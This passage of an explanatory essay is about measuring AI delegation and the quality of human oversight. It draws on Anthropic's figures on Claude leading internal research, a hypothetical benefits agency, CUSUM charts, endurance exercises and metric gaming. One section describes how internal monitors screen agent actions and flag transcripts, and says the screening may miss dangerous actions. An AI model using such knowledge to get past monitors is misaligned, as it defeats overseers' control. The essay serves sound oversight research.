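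AI companies can also see how people use their products. In its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) estimates how much autonomy users give Claude by having Claude answer questions about anonymized transcripts. The company found that people used Claude collaboratively in just over half of conversations on its consumer site, while automated use dominated the traffic from customers' own programs. The index measures delegation regularly, but it covers only one company's products and doesn't track what happens after a transcript ends. Like the January 2026 study of conversations with Claude, it can't show what an institution would do if Claude were unavailable.

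### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

The most detailed public example of rising delegation comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people and software oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

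The scale behind these figures came from Epoch AI, a research group that had listed more than 60 tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At level 4, called "leading", AI does most of the work while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. At level 5, AI works with no human involvement. Claude did not reach level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured, but more than 90% of that work was at least collaborative.

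*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and organized them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

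Even allowing for error, these ratings are good evidence that Claude's abilities grew quickly, and other evidence supports this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to Globaia, METR's best guess after working inside Anthropic was that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times was also plausible. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup in October 2026. The gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers.

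The 26% figure is much less informative about control. AI-led work includes human supervision by definition, and the rating doesn't test whether that supervision is any good. The benefits agency would get the same rating in its first year, when officials read the files, as in its tenth, when they only sign them.

The figure also doesn't show that people gave up a quarter of their work. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the "fraction of work done by AIs" doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a company has 100 tasks and AI leads one of them. AI then makes 34 extra experiments practical and leads them all. People still lead the same 99 tasks, but AI's share is now 35 out of 134, or 26%. But if AI led only 5% of the tasks and these included choosing which models to train, people would have given up a great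 deal.

Anthropic's figures on oversight bear more directly on control. Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by Reuters, that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. A second system checked finished work. IT之家 reports that this system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and sent the 50 or so with the highest priority to people, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

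The low blocking rate could mean that Claude seldom tries anything dangerous, or that the screening misses most of what it should catch. Planted tests would help show which is true, as they would at the benefits agency. Anthropic could have agents attempt a known set of forbidden actions and publish the share the screening stopped. It could also publish how often staff rejected Claude's work, how often they were right, and how much research a team could do in a week without Claude.

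The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that people were still reviewing code and that work had to wait for their review. But the delay also gives the company a reason to review less.

### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose so fast that almost any alarm would have noticed. Most institutions will probably change more slowly, and then a great deal depends on the baseline, the past level against which people compare a new reading. Let the share of decisions that AI makes at an agency start at 10% and rise by 2 percentage points every quarter. One alarm sounds if the share has risen at least 5 points since the last reading, and another if it has risen at least 5 points since the start:

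| Quarter | AI's share | Rise since last reading | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | | |
| 1 | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 16% | 2 points | 6 points: alarm |
| 40 | 90% | 2 points | 80 points |

The first alarm never sounds, even though AI makes 90% of decisions after ten years. The second sounds in the third quarter. People who judge by the recent past, as Twitter users did with the weather, are in effect relying on the first alarm.

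Recording a number is not enough to keep a baseline fixed. Accounts of where Anthropic's index started already differ slightly. Reuters gives 1% in March, while the company gives under 1% in February. The discrepancy hardly matters when the share reaches 26%, but a difference of a month or a percentage point could matter for slower changes.

The method also has to stay the same. Anthropic (2025) studied AI's effect on its own staff in August 2025 through a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and usage data. Comparing those results with the 2026 ratings wouldn't show a trend, because the methods differ. The same problem will arise when a new version of Claude does the grading, since it may be stricter or more lenient. The company could have both versions grade the same sample of past tasks to show how much of any change came from the grader.

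### Adding up small changes

With a fixed baseline, one odd reading can set off the alarm. Factories have had the same problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a solution, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small departures from a baseline until the total is too large to be luck. *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide from the statistics software company JMP, recommends the chart for gradual drift as well as small sudden shifts.

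The benefits agency could use one to follow how many planted errors its officials miss. It would go through four steps:

1. Fix the baseline. Auditors plant 100 errors a month. In the first year, while officials are still reading the files, they miss 20 a month on average. If each error has the same independent 20% chance of getting through, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies by luck, is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4.
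2. Choose an allowance. The auditors want to notice a lasting rise of one standard deviation, from 20 missed errors to 24. They set the allowance at half of that, which is 2.
3. Keep a running total. Each month they subtract the baseline and the allowance from the number of missed errors, and add the result to the total. If the total would fall below zero, they set it to zero, so that a good year can't hide a bad one that follows.
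4. Set a limit. They investigate when the total goes above 20, or five standard deviations.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, writes the running total as

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *y*ᵢ − *k* + *C*ᵢ₋₁)

where *y*ᵢ is the new reading's distance above the baseline in standard deviations and *k* is the allowance, here 0.5. A second total can watch for falls in the same way. With invented readings, the agency's chart might look like this, in missed errors:

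| Month | Missed errors | Minus 22 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 23 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 27 | 5 | 11 |
| 8 | 24 | 2 | 13 |
| 9 | 28 | 6 | 19 |
| 10 | 26 | 4 | 23: alarm |

The usual alternative is to set a limit for each reading, often three standard deviations above the baseline. Here that limit would be 32 missed errors, and no month's count came near it.

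Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. A good chart has a long average run when nothing has changed and a short one after a change. Bourazas's university lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), explain that a chart with an allowance of half the target shift detects that shift faster than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms.

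The engineering statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, tabulates average run lengths and concludes that cumulative-sum charts are better for shifts of two standard deviations or less. For the agency, the standard calculations give roughly these averages in months:

| Monthly average of missed errors | Cumulative-sum chart | Single-reading limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 (false alarm) | 930 | 741 |
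| Rises to 22 | 38 | 161 |
| Rises to 24 | 10 | 44 |
| Rises to 28 | 4 | 6 |
| Rises to 32 | 2.6 | 2 |

When officials begin to miss 24 errors a month instead of 20, the cumulative chart detects the change in less than a year on average, while the single-reading limit takes almost four years. The single-reading limit is faster only when the jump is large. These averages apply to a rise that happens at once, lasts, and leaves readings scattered in the usual bell curve. Both charts eventually detect a steady drift, and the cumulative chart's lead shrinks if the drift is fast.

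A rise from 20% to 22% still takes more than three years to detect, but the auditors could shorten this by planting more errors. If they planted 400 a month, the rise would equal one standard deviation, and they could detect it with the chart in about ten months.

The method fails if someone keeps updating the baseline. A factory has good reason to update its baseline after it installs a better machine. But if the agency replaced its baseline every January with the previous year's average, the chart would hide most of a slow decline. The chart can also show only that a change probably isn't due to chance, not whether it is harmful.

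### Showing slow change as yes or no

An auditor can detect a slow change and still fail to interest anyone in it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested a way to present such a change. Some participants saw a town's average winter temperatures over many years, and others saw whether its lake froze each winter. Both records reflected the same warming trend. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no record rated the impact of climate change 0.4 standard deviations higher, a modest but useful difference.

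Follow-up experiments with another 398 people suggested that this happened because the yes-or-no record made a gradual change look sudden.

The agency could report its fallback in the same way. Each year it might test what percentage of a week's cases its staff could decide by hand in that time, with results of 130%, 121%, 112%, 104%, 97% and 90%. A legislator might skim past the fall from 104% to 97%. The change would be harder to miss if the agency reported whether it could get through a week without its software, because the answer would switch from yes to no in the fifth year.

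The yes-or-no record is simpler, but its answer stays "yes" while the result falls from 130% to 104%, and most of the useful warning time passes. Auditors should therefore track the full numbers and use the yes-or-no version to explain them. They should also choose the cutoff before they see the data, or they could pick one that makes any trend look dramatic. The experiments measured how serious people thought a change was, and people may rate a danger higher without doing anything about it.

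### Working without the software

The direct way to measure endurance is to have an institution work without its AI. Suppose the benefits agency receives 1,000 claims a day and its staff can decide 300 by hand. The backlog grows by 700 a day, so after *d* days a new claimant must wait 700*d*/300 days. If the law requires a decision within 30 days, the agency has about 13 days before it breaks the law. If staff could decide 600 a day, it would have 45 days. Doubling the number of claims staff can decide more than triples the time the agency has to repair or replace its software.

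An exercise should also test the quality of the decisions, since staff might work fast but badly. Some skills also fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they seldom practiced. But they often had trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. A short exercise at the agency might find that staff could still fill in the forms but not weigh conflicting medical evidence.

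Unplanned shutdowns sometimes provide a harder test of whether people can still do the work themselves. In March 2019 ransomware shut down computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company. Some of its plants kept running by hand, partly with help from retired workers who remembered the old procedures. The company recovered, but a plant that depends on retired workers has a weaker fallback each year, as fewer of them are able to help.

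An agency that knows the date of a planned exercise can postpone difficult cases or bring back retired caseworkers for the week, so auditors should set the date and allow only current staff to take part. A week may be too short to expose problems that build up over a month. Agencies may also depend on the same temporary staff, so a government should have several agencies run the exercise at once.

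The exercise could delay payments to real people. A less disruptive option is for staff to decide a random tenth of cases before they see the software's recommendation. This continuously measures how well they decide alone and keeps them in practice, though it doesn't test what happens when the software stops altogether.

That practice may matter as much as the measurement. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that many safeguards rely on skills that people lose through disuse. For example, a right to challenge an AI system's decision is of little use if nobody can judge the challenge. Sahoo proposes that people keep making some important decisions themselves, even if they are slower, to preserve those skills. In his simulations, weaker safeguards delayed the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 but did not prevent it.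 Those numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not a forecast, but the argument for starting exercises early doesn't depend on them, because it is too late to start once an agency's experienced staff have left.

### When measures mislead

Once a measure affects people's budgets or reputations, they have a reason to improve the number without improving what it stands for. Officials told to overrule the software more often could change trivial details in each file. An agency told to reduce AI's share of decisions could have a person press a key to approve each one. Planted errors are harder to manipulate because officials don't know which files contain them, although an agency could buy software to detect them. Using several measures helps, since a trick that improves one will often worsen another. For example, trivial changes to recommendations that were already correct would raise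 the overruling rate but lower the share of overrulings that were right.

There is no agreed threshold for too much delegation. Even a threshold that a company writes for itself can be disputed, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold showed. IFP, a think tank, proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and encouraging companies that pass a threshold to move resources elsewhere, such as into new applications of existing AI. This structure is sensible, but someone still has to set the threshold.

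The benefits agency could start from its original promises to the legislature. If it promised a return to manual work within a month but has an endurance of only 13 days and no plan for the rest, it has broken that promise, which is clear without a general theory of disempowerment. The first threshold can also be cautious if crossing it only leads to a step that takes little effort, as with the prearranged triggers discussed earlier.

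Delegation is often good. Software may decide claims faster and more fairly than tired officials, and Chan and colleagues describe ways that AI could make oversight easier. AI systems leave detailed logs, can help check other systems' work, and can free people from routine tasks to spend more time on review. An alarm triggered by every rise in AI's share of decisions would discourage these uses. It makes more sense to investigate when the share rises and officials also catch fewer planted errors or endurance falls. If the share doubles but the other measures hold steady, the agency is probably using software well.

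The hardest objection is that institutions may also hand the measuring to AI. Anthropic's index already relies on Claude to study and rate the work. Surveying people isn't necessarily better. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about overall risk. METR cited the small sample, the framing of the questions, and earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

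People can check the software by grading a random sample. If trained reviewers regraded a random 200 of Anthropic's 15,000 tasks and judged that Claude led 26% of them, chance error would be about 6 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to catch a badly wrong headline figure, and grading a thousand tasks would reduce the error to about 3 points. The reviewers would need to see the original records instead of Claude's summary of them, and to grade each task before seeing Claude's rating. They would also need to keep grading for themselves, because reviewers who came to rely on Claude's ratings would lose the same skill as the officials at the benefits agency did.
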